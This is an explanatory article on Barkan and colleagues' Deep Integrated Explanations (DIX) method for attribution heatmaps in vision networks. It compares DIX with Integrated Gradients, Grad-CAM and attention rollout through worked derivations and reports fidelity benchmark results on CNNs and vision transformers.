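# Deep Integrated Explanations (DIX): Oren Barkan's method for attributing the outputs of vision networks

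## Attribution maps, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

Deep Integrated Explanations (DIX) produces heatmaps that show which parts of an image a vision network relied on when it assigned the image to a class. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023), a peer-reviewed paper in the proceedings of the ACM International Conference on Information and Knowledge Management (CIKM), held in Birmingham, United Kingdom, in October 2023 (pages 57 to 67). Oren Barkan and Yehonatan Elisha, both of the Open University of Israel, contributed equally. Their co-authors, Jonathan Weill, Yuval Asher, Amit Eshel and Noam Koenigstein, were at Tel Aviv University. Elisha also wrote a 2023 master's thesis on the method, of the same title, which Barkan supervised.

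DIX combines ideas from two older methods. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's gradients along a path that ends at the image, and Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the network's inner layers instead of the pixels.

### Attribution maps and the plain gradient

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class it was trained to recognize, such as "tripod" or "sea lion". An attribution map (Barkan and colleagues write "explanation map") is a heatmap of how much each part of the image contributed to one of these scores. The map depends on the class as well as the image, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should highlight the cat and not the dog.

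People use such maps to check what a network bases its predictions on. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that predicts "healthy". Its user may want to know whether the prediction rests on relevant clinical information or on some feature that happened to correlate with health in the data. The map can only show this if it has fidelity, meaning that it reflects what the output depends on, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also marks pixels on the leaf. Someone who expected it to mark only the insect would call that a mistake, but the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly.

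The simplest attribution map is the gradient, the partial derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. This fully explains a linear model, whose score is a sum of coefficients times feature values, plus a constant. The gradient consists of the coefficients, and each product is one feature's share of the score.

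Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient describes them only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show what can go wrong with a function of one variable,

$$f(x) = \min(x, 1).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from a baseline of 0, the reference point that stands for missing information, to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only $x$ changed, so the whole increase should be attributed to it. But the function is flat beyond 1, so the gradient at 2 is 0, and multiplying it by the input still gives 0. A network can behave similarly once it has ample evidence for a class. Small changes to a pixel then don't affect the score, and the gradient goes to zero at exactly the features that produced the decision. Sundararajan and colleagues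 report that, in practice, gradients then tend to highlight irrelevant features.

Gradients can also be noisy. Samek and colleagues describe the "shattered gradient" effect, in which the gradient of a deep network locally resembles white noise. When they fed consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a standard image network, the gradient changed far more quickly from frame to frame than the score for "barbell" did. In ReLU networks, the number of jumps in the gradient can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case.

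### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat region by looking at the whole way from the baseline to the input. For images they suggest a black image as the baseline. A straight line connects it to the actual image, so that the points in between are darkened copies of the photograph. IG averages the gradient over all these points and multiplies the average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between image and baseline:

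$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the class score, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, $i$ the index of a pixel value, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the path covered from $x'$ to $x$.

For $\min(x, 1)$, the path runs from 0 to 2 through the points $2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. A computer replaces the integral with a finite sum. If it uses the midpoints of ten equal steps (0.1, 0.3, ..., 1.9), the derivative is 1 at five of them, and the result is again exactly 1. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, real networks require 20 to 300 evaluations.

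That the answer came out as the full change is no accident of the example. IG satisfies completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the class score at the input minus the class score at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path, where the small changes in the score add up to the overall change. If the network gives the black image a score near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues found for image models, the values in the map add up to roughly the class score.

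Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the variables. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, IG assigns the entire change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, switches the variables from baseline to input one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each variable one half. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either is somewhat subjective. They argue for the straight line on grounds of symmetry. Any smooth path from baseline to input yields complete attributions, but only the straight line guarantees that two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values receive equal credit.

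On photographs, IG maps tend to look grainy, with bright dots scattered over the object and often around it. The formula scores each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image separately, without tying a pixel's score to its neighbour's, so the scores pick up the noise in the gradients. Averaging along the path cancels some of this noise, but *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a substantial amount remains. The path can also make the problem worse, because it crosses regions where, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the model may behave erratically. Most networks were not trained on photographs at a tenth of their brightness, for example. The path also brings in all features at the same rate, including both broad structure and fine-grained noise, which *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature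 Attribution* (2026) says is often poorly suited to image data.

IG and its relatives integrate over the image alone and ignore the network's activations, which Barkan and colleagues believe makes these methods miss some key features. A better path through pixel space could address noise along the path, but in their view, fixing this problem requires integrating outside pixel space.

The attribution map also depends on the choice of baseline, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. With a black baseline, the black parts of an object receive no attribution, even when the network used them. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists this among the weaknesses of IG on images.

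### Grad-CAM

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes an image through a series of layers, each of which applies many small filters to the previous layer's output. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of values, called an activation map, that shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers, whose maps are smaller, respond to parts of objects.

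Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take their heatmap from the last convolutional layer. They expect the best compromise there, since the layer already responds to meaningful parts of objects and still keeps track of position, which the fully connected layers that follow in many networks discard. The computation has two steps. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$ (before softmax, the operation that turns scores into probabilities), Grad-CAM first gives each channel $k$ a weight, the average of the score's gradient over all $Z$ cells of the channel's activation map $A^k$:

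$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the activation maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A cell scores high when channels that favour the class are strongly active there. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes spread beyond the class and located objects less well.

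Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image, and its maps differ clearly between classes. In a test on VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region and compared it with boxes that people had drawn. The error was 56.5 percent for Grad-CAM and 61.1 percent for maps from plain gradients. This result is evidence that Grad-CAM finds objects, but it is weaker evidence of fidelity, as the example of the butterfly on its leaf illustrates.

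Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has a small grid. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNet101, a 101-layer CNN on which Barkan and colleagues tested DIX. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the network's last convolutional stage produces 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 cells. A Grad-CAM map of this layer therefore has 49 values, each for a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarging it to the size of the image blurs the edges without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues note that, for a picture of a tiger cat, the map locates the cat but cannot show that the network classified it as a *tiger* cat because of its stripes. Earlier layers have finer grids, but they found that Grad-CAM distinguishes classes much less well there.

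One possible reason is that Grad-CAM computes its weights from the gradient at a single point, the activations that the image produced, so it is open to the same failure as the plain gradient in $\min(x, 1)$. The last layer of ResNet101 avoids this failure because the network after it only averages each activation map and feeds the averages into one linear layer. The score before softmax therefore has the same gradient at every point and cannot saturate. At earlier layers, nonlinear layers stand between the activations and the score, and the gradient at one point may again be a poor measure of how the activations produced the score. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient over the grid, which discards any differences between positions.

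### Vision transformers and attention rollout

Some vision networks have no activation maps of this kind. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the architecture that already dominated language processing, can classify images well without convolutions. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, the way a language model treats a word. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens. The network also adds a class token (CLS), which corresponds to no part of the image. This token collects information from the patches, and the network computes the class scores from the token's final state (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

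Tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own matrix of weights. Each row of a matrix belongs to one token, holds the weights with which that token draws on every token, and sums to 1. The class token's row includes one weight per patch, so it can be displayed as a heatmap. By the later layers, however, each token already mixes information from many others, so a high weight on a patch's token no longer implies a large contribution from that patch of the image.

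Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. They average the heads of each layer into one matrix $W^{(l)}$ and mix it in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, because a transformer layer adds its result to what each token already held. Then they multiply the matrices across all $L$ layers:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

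The matrix product sums the contributions of every route through the network. If, in the second layer, the class token takes 0.3 of its content from a token that took 0.5 of its own from a certain patch in the first layer, that route contributes 0.15. For an image, removing the first entry from the class token's row of the product and reshaping the rest gives a 14 × 14 heatmap.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. In a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, they blanked out one word at a time and recorded the effect on the prediction. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.71 for rollout at the last layer and 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment model, they used input gradients as the reference instead, and the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, which gives little support to either method.

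Rollout also uses no information about the class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that it returns the same map of an image for every class and cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) nevertheless favours rollout for some purposes, as the most direct readout of how a transformer routes information. But an attribution map, in the sense used here, has to refer to one class score. Gradients can supply that reference, which rollout lacks.

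IG's attributions add up exactly to the change in the class score, but IG computes them over noisy pixels. Grad-CAM works with more meaningful units but relies on the gradient at a single point. The proof of completeness does not require the path to run through images. The part of a network above any inner layer is itself a function from that layer's activations to the class scores, and its gradients can be integrated too. Barkan and colleagues therefore treat IG as the special case in which the chosen layer is the input. DIX takes the path integral in the inner layers, where Grad-CAM takes its gradients.

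## How DIX computes a map

To explain a prediction, DIX runs the image through the network once and records the activations $x^l$ of an inner layer $l$. The part of the network above that layer, $f^l$, turns these activations into class scores. The prediction stays the same, $f^l(x^l) = f(x)$, but DIX treats the activations as the input, whereas IG uses the pixels. The layer has to keep the spatial layout of the image, though possibly at a lower resolution, so that the score for each cell can be assigned to the matching region of the image. Convolutional layers keep this layout.

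### The path integral at an inner layer

The path starts from a baseline $z^l$, which is now a set of activations instead of an image. A straight line connects it to the actual activations. Leaving out the layer index,

$$r(t) = z + t\,(x - z), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Along this line, the score of class $k$ moves from $f_k(z)$ to $f_k(x)$. By the chain rule, its change over a short step is a sum over all activations, in which each activation contributes its partial derivative times the distance it moves. Adding up the steps gives

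$$f_k(x) - f_k(z) = \sum_i \int_0^1 g_i(t)\,(x_i - z_i)\,dt, \qquad g_i(t) = \frac{\partial f_k(r(t))}{\partial r_i}.$$

Each term of the sum belongs to one activation and can serve as its share of the score difference. The shares together form a map of the layer,

$$m = (x - z)\circ\int_0^1 g(t)\,dt,$$

where $\circ$ stands for element-by-element multiplication. This map satisfies completeness at any layer. At $l = 0$ the formula is that of IG.

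Suppose a toy network has two activations at the layer, and the part above the layer multiplies them, $f(r_1, r_2) = r_1 r_2$. The baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the image produces the activations $(2, 3)$, so the path runs through the points $(2t, 3t)$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to the first activation is $r_2 = 3t$, and this activation changes by 2 along the path, so its share is $\int_0^1 3t \cdot 2\,dt = 3$. For the second activation, the derivative is $r_1 = 2t$ and the change is 3, so its share is also 3. The shares sum to 6, which is the network's score for the image.

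### The extra factor

DIX departs from this map by putting the interpolated activation into the integral alongside its gradient. The general definition is

$$m_{\mathrm{DIX}} = \psi\left(\int_0^1 \phi\big(r(t), g(t)\big)\circ(x - z)\,dt\right).$$

The function $\phi$ combines activations and gradients, and $\psi$ resizes the result to match the image. Both functions depend on the type of network. For CNNs, $\phi$ is the product $r(t)\circ g(t)$.

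The derivation does not require this factor. Barkan and colleagues justify it by reporting that it improved the maps both visually and in their measurements. They also reason that an activation map is high where the network has detected a pattern, and the gradient measures how much the class score depends on that detection, so places where both are large and have the same sign should matter most. They cite Grad-CAM and its successors as precedents for using activations together with gradients. But the plain integral already multiplies the gradients by the activation, because with a baseline of zero the distance $x - z$ is the activation itself. DIX therefore weights each gradient by the activation twice, which goes further than the precedents.

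The second weighting breaks completeness. In the toy network, the first activation now receives

$$\int_0^1 2t\cdot 3t\cdot 2\,dt = 4,$$

and the second $\int_0^1 3t\cdot 2t\cdot 3\,dt = 6$. The total is 10, although the score is still 6. Multiplying both values by 0.6 would restore the total but leave the attributions at 2.4 and 3.6, where the plain integral gave equal shares. A heatmap shows only relative values, so the wrong total would do no harm by itself. The change in proportions is visible.

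The extra factor also makes an activation's attribution depend on the scale at which the network stores it. Suppose the toy network stores its first activation as 20 instead of 2, and the next layer divides by ten to compensate. The network still computes the same function. The activation's gradient shrinks tenfold while its distance from the baseline grows tenfold, so the plain integral doesn't change. But the extra factor also grows tenfold, and nothing offsets it.

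| Map of the toy network | First activation | Second activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain path integral | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| With the extra factor | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| With the extra factor, first activation stored at ten times its size | 40 | 6 | 46 |

A channel can thus dominate a DIX map because its values are large, even if it contributes no more to the score than other channels. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it multiplies by the activation only once. Normalisation layers in trained networks limit differences in scale between channels, but DIX does not correct for any that remain.

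Researchers disagree about how much the loss of completeness matters. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, calls completeness "neither a necessary nor sufficient condition" for good explanations. Its argument against sufficiency is hard to fault, because anyone can rescale a completely flat map until it sums to the right total, and the map still explains nothing. Its argument against necessity is that established methods without completeness score well in fidelity tests, so it depends on those tests being reliable. The paper's own method still uses a version of the idea, adjusting a map until the attributions inside many different regions roughly match the network's response when only those regions are visible. *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, on methods of the Grad-CAM family, disagrees and calls completeness "the key to faithfulness"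 in its subtitle. Without completeness, the value of a cell in a DIX map is not a portion of the class score, as it would be with IG.

### Ten steps and an average over layers

In practice, a sum over $N$ points on the path replaces the integral:

$$m_{\mathrm{DIX}} \approx \psi\left(\frac{x - z}{N}\circ\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi\big(r(\tfrac{n}{N}),\, g(\tfrac{n}{N})\big)\right), \qquad N = 10.$$

The points lie at the end of each step, so the sum includes the actual activations but not the baseline. This makes it a rough approximation, giving 4.62 and 6.93 for the toy network instead of 4 and 6. The ratio is still correct because both integrands grow in the same way along the path, which may not hold in a real network.

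Ten steps are fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary for IG. Barkan and colleagues say DIX takes about as much computation as IG, apart from the work that $\phi$ and $\psi$ add. However, a step of DIX often takes less, since it involves only the part of the network above layer $l$, while IG has to carry gradients back to the pixels. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), a sister method with many of the same components. A graphics processor can also handle all ten points as one batch.

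Each layer yields its own map, and DIX averages the maps of a chosen set of layers $S$:

$$m_{\mathrm{DIX}}^{S} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S} m_{\mathrm{DIX}}^{l}.$$

The formula allows $S$ to contain every layer, or the image itself, but the versions that Barkan and colleagues tested use only the last layer (DIX1), the last two (DIX2) or the last three (DIX3). DIX computes each layer's map with a separate integral along a path through that layer's activations, so the integrals are not nested.

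The average gives the layers equal weight only if their maps have similar ranges. For example, if two cells have the values 8 and 0 in one layer's map and 0.1 and 0.3 in another's, their averages are 4.05 and 0.15, so the second map has almost no influence. Dividing each map by its maximum first would change the averages to 0.67 and 0.5, but the published formula doesn't include this step. Ranges may well differ between layers of a CNN, which have different numbers of channels and cells and different typical gradients, so normalising the maps could visibly change the heatmap.

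### Convolutional networks

For a CNN, Barkan and colleagues create the baseline by filling each channel with the lowest value in its activation map. Every channel is therefore uniform at the start of the path and carries no information about position. As $t$ increases, the pattern in each channel grows from that lowest value to its full strength.

DIX multiplies the activation, gradient and distance for every cell in every channel and sums the products over the ten steps. It then averages over the channels to get one grid, which it enlarges to the size of the image. Unlike Grad-CAM, it doesn't average the gradient over the grid beforehand, so a channel can count in favour of the class in one part of the image and against it in another.

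The choice of baseline has a side effect similar to that of the black image in IG. A cell at its channel's minimum equals the baseline, so the channel contributes nothing to the map at that cell. If a channel is equally active everywhere, for instance because it responds to a texture that fills the picture, it contributes nothing anywhere on the map, even if the class score depends heavily on it.

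DIX can also give positive attribution to a change that lowers the class score, because its rule is that activation and gradient should have the same sign, and both can be negative. In ResNet101, each block ends in a ReLU, so activations are never negative and the sign of an attribution follows that of the gradient. ConvNeXt, another CNN in the experiments, allows negative activations. Suppose a cell has an activation of −1 in a channel whose minimum is −2, and the gradient is a constant −1. Moving from −2 to −1 lowers the class score by 1, so the plain integral assigns −1. DIX multiplies the gradient by the activation, which is negative all along the path, and assigns +1.5.

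The resolution of a DIX map depends on which layers it uses. In their work on IIA, Barkan and colleagues report that the last layer of ResNet101 has a grid of 7 × 7 cells and the second-to-last has 14 × 14, so they count whole stages of the network as layers. Counted this way, the third map in DIX3 has 28 × 28 cells. DIX2 and DIX3 can therefore draw finer outlines than Grad-CAM does from the last layer, but each cell still covers at least 8 × 8 pixels.

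### The last layer of ResNet

At the last of these layers, one can work out the integral by hand, because only averaging and a linear classifier follow it. The class score before softmax, known as the logit, is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k,$$

where $A^k$ is the activation map of channel $k$, $w_k^c$ the classifier's weight for that channel and class, and $b^c$ a constant. The derivative with respect to any cell of channel $k$ is therefore $g = w_k^c/49$ at all ten steps.

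If DIX explains the logit, $g$ moves outside the integral. For a cell with activation $x$ in a channel with minimum $z$, the definition gives

$$g\,(x - z)\int_0^1 \big(z + t(x - z)\big)\,dt = g\,(x - z)\,\frac{x + z}{2} = \frac{g\,(x^2 - z^2)}{2}.$$

The path adds no information about the gradient here. One evaluation at the actual activations would supply everything the formula needs.

The comparison with Grad-CAM is just as direct. Without the extra factor and with a baseline of zero, each cell receives $g\,x$. Averaging over the 2,048 channels gives

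$$\frac{1}{2048}\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{49}\,A_{ij}^k.$$

Grad-CAM's weight for each channel is also $w_k^c/49$, so the two maps differ only by a constant factor before Grad-CAM sets its negative values to zero. Using the channel minimum as the baseline only subtracts the same amount from every cell, so their ranking doesn't change.

At this layer, only the squaring of activations is specific to DIX. Suppose four cells of one channel have activations 0, 1, 2 and 4, with a minimum of 0 and a positive weight. Grad-CAM credits the cells in proportion to their activations, so the strongest gets 4/7 of the channel's total, or 57 percent. DIX credits them in proportion to 0, 1, 4 and 16, so the strongest gets 16/21, or 76 percent. Squaring concentrates the map on its peaks and favours channels with a few very active cells over channels with moderate activity in many. The network's logit is linear in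 the activations, which gives no reason to square them, so whether the network relies on those peaks to the same degree has to be tested empirically.

These conclusions depend on the score. Barkan and colleagues describe the network's output as a vector that assigns a score to each class, which fits logits and softmax probabilities equally well. For the probability $p_c$ of class $c$, the gradient is

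$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = p_c\Big(\frac{w_k^c}{49} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{w_k^{j}}{49}\Big),$$

with the inner sum running over all classes. This gradient changes along the path, because the probabilities do. When the network is nearly certain of its answer, the two terms in the brackets almost cancel and the gradient at the actual activations is close to zero. Points nearer the baseline can then still show which channels separated the class from its rivals. So an implementation that explains probabilities gains something from the path even at the last layer, and one that explains logits does not.

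The shortcut applies only when the part of the network after the activations is linear. ConvNeXt has a normalisation step between the averaging and the classifier, which makes even the logit nonlinear in the activations. At the earlier ResNet layers that DIX2 and DIX3 include, the gradient can change from step to step with either kind of score.

### Vision transformers

For ViTs, DIX interpolates the attention matrices, which scales the exchange of information between tokens in one block from zero to its actual strength. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so Barkan and colleagues use zero as the baseline. Over the ten steps, a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.04, then 0.08, and so on up to 0.4. Each row of the scaled matrix sums to $t$ instead of 1. The network then continues from the scaled matrices in the usual way, as Barkan and colleagues spell out for IIA. It multiplies them by the tokens'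 value vectors, which hold the content that attention transfers, and passes the resulting tokens to the next block.

With several heads per block and many blocks, a product at a single layer does not give a map of the image. To combine the matrices, Barkan and colleagues use a modified attention rollout that they call gradient rollout. The *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) define it as

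$$A'_b = I + P_b, \quad P_b = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}(A_b\circ G_b), \qquad \mathrm{GR} = A'_1 A'_2\cdots A'_B,$$

where $A_b$ holds the attention matrices of block $b$, $G_b$ the gradients of the class score with respect to them, $I$ is the identity matrix and $B$ the number of blocks. If the class token gives one patch a weight of 0.3 with a gradient of 2, and another a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.1, the entries are 0.6 and −0.05. The patch with less attention now counts for more. The formula keeps negative entries, so a route through two blocks with a negative entry in each ends up with a positive product.

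As in plain rollout, DIX takes the class token's row of the result, reshapes it into a 14 × 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The product covers all blocks even in DIX1, since the number in the name refers only to the blocks whose attention DIX scales along a path.

Barkan and colleagues mention in a footnote that adding the matrices works about as well as multiplying them. Expanding the product suggests why:

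$$\mathrm{GR} = I + \sum_b P_b + \sum_{a<b} P_a P_b + \dots$$

If the entries of the matrices $P_b$ are small, the later terms are much smaller, and the product is close to a plain sum. The order of multiplication would then hardly matter, even though the supplement prints the blocks from first to last and Abnar and Zuidema multiply from last to first. But routes through several blocks, which were the original reason for rollout, would contribute little to gradient rollout.

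The general DIX formula cannot be applied here as printed. It multiplies the integrand by $x - z$, a stack of 197 × 197 attention matrices, but gradient rollout produces a 14 × 14 grid, so the two cannot be multiplied element by element. Barkan and colleagues refer readers to their code for the exact computation of gradient rollout. The simplest consistent reading is that DIX drops the factor $x - z$ and averages the ten grids. The attention weights would then enter each block's term only once, through $A_b\circ G_b$, and the ViT maps would lack the squaring that shapes the CNN maps. Completeness would still fail, because each gradient at the interpolated block is multiplied by the scaled weight $tA_b$ instead of the full weight $A_b$ that a complete sum requires, and because the other blocks add their own terms.

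## What the experiments show about fidelity

Nobody knows in advance which parts of a photograph a network relies on, so researchers can't check a DIX map against a correct one. Instead, they test its fidelity indirectly, using the map to choose which parts of the image to remove or keep and then measuring how the network's output changes. Barkan and colleagues ran eight tests of this kind and acknowledge that the field has no single agreed measure of fidelity.

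### The eight tests

Four of the tests black out pixels step by step. NEG (negative perturbation) starts with the pixels that the map ranks lowest, and POS (positive perturbation) with those it ranks highest. Both track how long the network keeps its original prediction. If the map is good, the prediction should last long under NEG and change quickly under POS. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better for NEG and lower for POS.

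INS and DEL black out pixels in the same two orders but track the probability of the predicted class instead. INS is short for insertion, which normally starts with an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, points out that removing the least relevant regions first leaves the same regions visible as adding the most relevant ones first, so INS is insertion run backwards.

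These four tests use only the rank order of the pixels' values. If all values in a map are positive, doubling or squaring them doesn't change the results. Completeness therefore gives IG no advantage over DIX, which lacks it, on these tests.

ADP (average drop percentage) and PIC (percentage increase in confidence) are both measured after multiplying the image by the map, so that pixels with low scores become darker. ADP measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls on average. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a 25 percent drop, and a rise counts as zero. PIC is the percentage of images for which the probability rises, for instance because the map has hidden a confusing background. Barkan and colleagues call ADP problematic because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image intact and gets a perfect score, but they include it for comparison with earlier work.

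SIC and AIC (softmax and accuracy information curves) start with a blurred image and sharpen the most important regions first. They plot the network's performance against the amount of information in the image, which can be estimated from its compressed size. AIC tracks accuracy, while Barkan and colleagues describe SIC as tracking the entropy of the network's output. But entropy measures uncertainty, and they count higher SIC values as better, so the scores presumably reflect confidence in the class instead.

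The eight scores amount to about four separate experiments, because each pair (NEG and INS, POS and DEL, ADP and PIC, SIC and AIC) measures the same kind of altered image in two ways. The tests are standard, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) still uses six of the eight to compare attribution methods on a vision transformer.

### Results

Barkan and colleagues tested DIX on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and explained the class that the network predicted for each image. They used three CNNs (ResNet101, DenseNet201 and ConvNeXt-Base) and two transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Small). On the CNNs, they compared DIX with ten other methods: IG and two variants of it, Grad-CAM and five related methods, and FullGrad, which also uses the gradients of the network's bias terms. On the transformers, they compared it with Transformer Attribution and Generic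 Attention Explainability, both by Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

The scores for ResNet101 show the general pattern on CNNs.

| Test | Better | IG | Grad-CAM | DIX2 | DIX3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | higher | 45.66 | 56.41 | 56.28 | 57.13 |
| POS | lower | 17.24 | 17.82 | 15.69 | 17.11 |
| INS | higher | 39.87 | 48.14 | 48.09 | 48.91 |
| DEL | lower | 13.49 | 13.97 | 12.84 | 13.36 |
| ADP | lower | 37.52 | 17.87 | 15.68 | 16.02 |
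| PIC | higher | 19.94 | 36.69 | 40.21 | 37.29 |
| SIC | higher | 54.67 | 76.91 | 77.61 | 78.12 |
| AIC | higher | 51.92 | 74.36 | 76.09 | 76.34 |

DIX3 is far ahead of IG on NEG and SIC but only 0.13 points ahead on POS and DEL. Its lead over Grad-CAM is small on every metric, including NEG (0.72 points) and SIC (1.21). This may be partly because the two methods are so similar at the last layer of ResNet101, after which the network is linear.

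Across the five networks and eight tests, DIX3 beats every rival in all 40 cases, though some margins are slim. On DenseNet201, for example, it scores 58.25 on NEG, against 58.01 for LIFT-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM. DIX2 wins 36 of the 40 cases, losing on NEG and INS for both ResNet101 and DenseNet201. On these two networks, however, DIX2 does better than DIX3 on POS, DEL, ADP and PIC, so adding a third layer helps on some tests and hurts on others.

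The margins are wider on ViT-Base. DIX3 scores 56.94 on NEG and 14.85 on POS, against 54.61 and 17.03 for the better of its two rivals. The comparison with IG is also much more one-sided than on ResNet101. IG does badly here even on the tests that suit it on CNNs, scoring 22.43 on POS and 17.90 on DEL, compared with 14.85 and 12.16 for DIX3.

DIX3 also comes first in every segmentation test. These tests measure how well a map overlaps with outlines that people drew around objects, on three collections of 1,449 to 5,000 images. On the ImageNet collection, for example, its mean overlap is 54.16 percent for ResNet101, compared with 53.29 for the best rival, Grad-CAM++. Barkan and colleagues caution that a method can be better at segmentation without being better at explanation. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found evidence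 for this: whether a map's highest point falls on the object had almost no correlation with insertion or deletion scores. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, similarly argue that better overlap with a lesion in a medical scan does not establish that the classifier relies on it.

### Which part of DIX helps

DIX differs from Grad-CAM in several ways at once, so its lead could come from the path integral, the extra activation factor, the additional layers or the position-by-position gradients. An ablation study removes or changes one component at a time to find out. Barkan and colleagues tested DIX1, which uses only the last layer, and a version of DIX3 that integrates plain gradients without the extra factor. These are the results on ResNet101, with Grad-CAM for comparison:

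| Test | Better | Grad-CAM | DIX1 | DIX3 with plain gradients | DIX3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | higher | 56.41 | 55.47 | 56.05 | 57.13 |
| POS | lower | 17.82 | 17.47 | 18.13 | 17.11 |
| INS | higher | 48.14 | 47.53 | 47.88 | 48.91 |
| DEL | lower | 13.97 | 13.72 | 14.52 | 13.36 |
| ADP | lower | 17.87 | 17.21 | 17.43 | 16.02 |
| PIC | higher | 36.69 | 36.54 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| SIC | higher | 76.91 | 76.85 | 76.13 | 78.12 |
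| AIC | higher | 74.36 | 75.48 | 74.88 | 76.34 |

DIX1 and Grad-CAM each score better on four tests. DIX1 is better on POS and DEL and worse on NEG and INS, as one might expect if squaring the activations mainly sharpens the peaks of the map. So at this layer, the DIX method as a whole has no clear advantage over Grad-CAM.

Adding the second-to-last layer improves all eight scores. When Barkan and colleagues multiplied the two layers' maps instead of averaging them, PIC fell from 40.21 to 28.46. They explain that a region then needs high values in both maps to show up.

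The version with plain gradients is the most informative because it is closest to the theory. If it keeps the distance from the baseline, as the general formula does, it is the ordinary path integral applied at three layers, and it satisfies completeness. It still scores worse than Grad-CAM on five of the eight tests. Restoring the extra factor improves every score and puts DIX3 ahead, so on ResNet101 the lead over Grad-CAM depends on the one component that doesn't follow from the derivation.

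On ViT-Base, both reduced versions still beat the two rival methods on seven tests and lose only on SIC, so neither the additional blocks nor the extra attention factor is needed for most of the lead.

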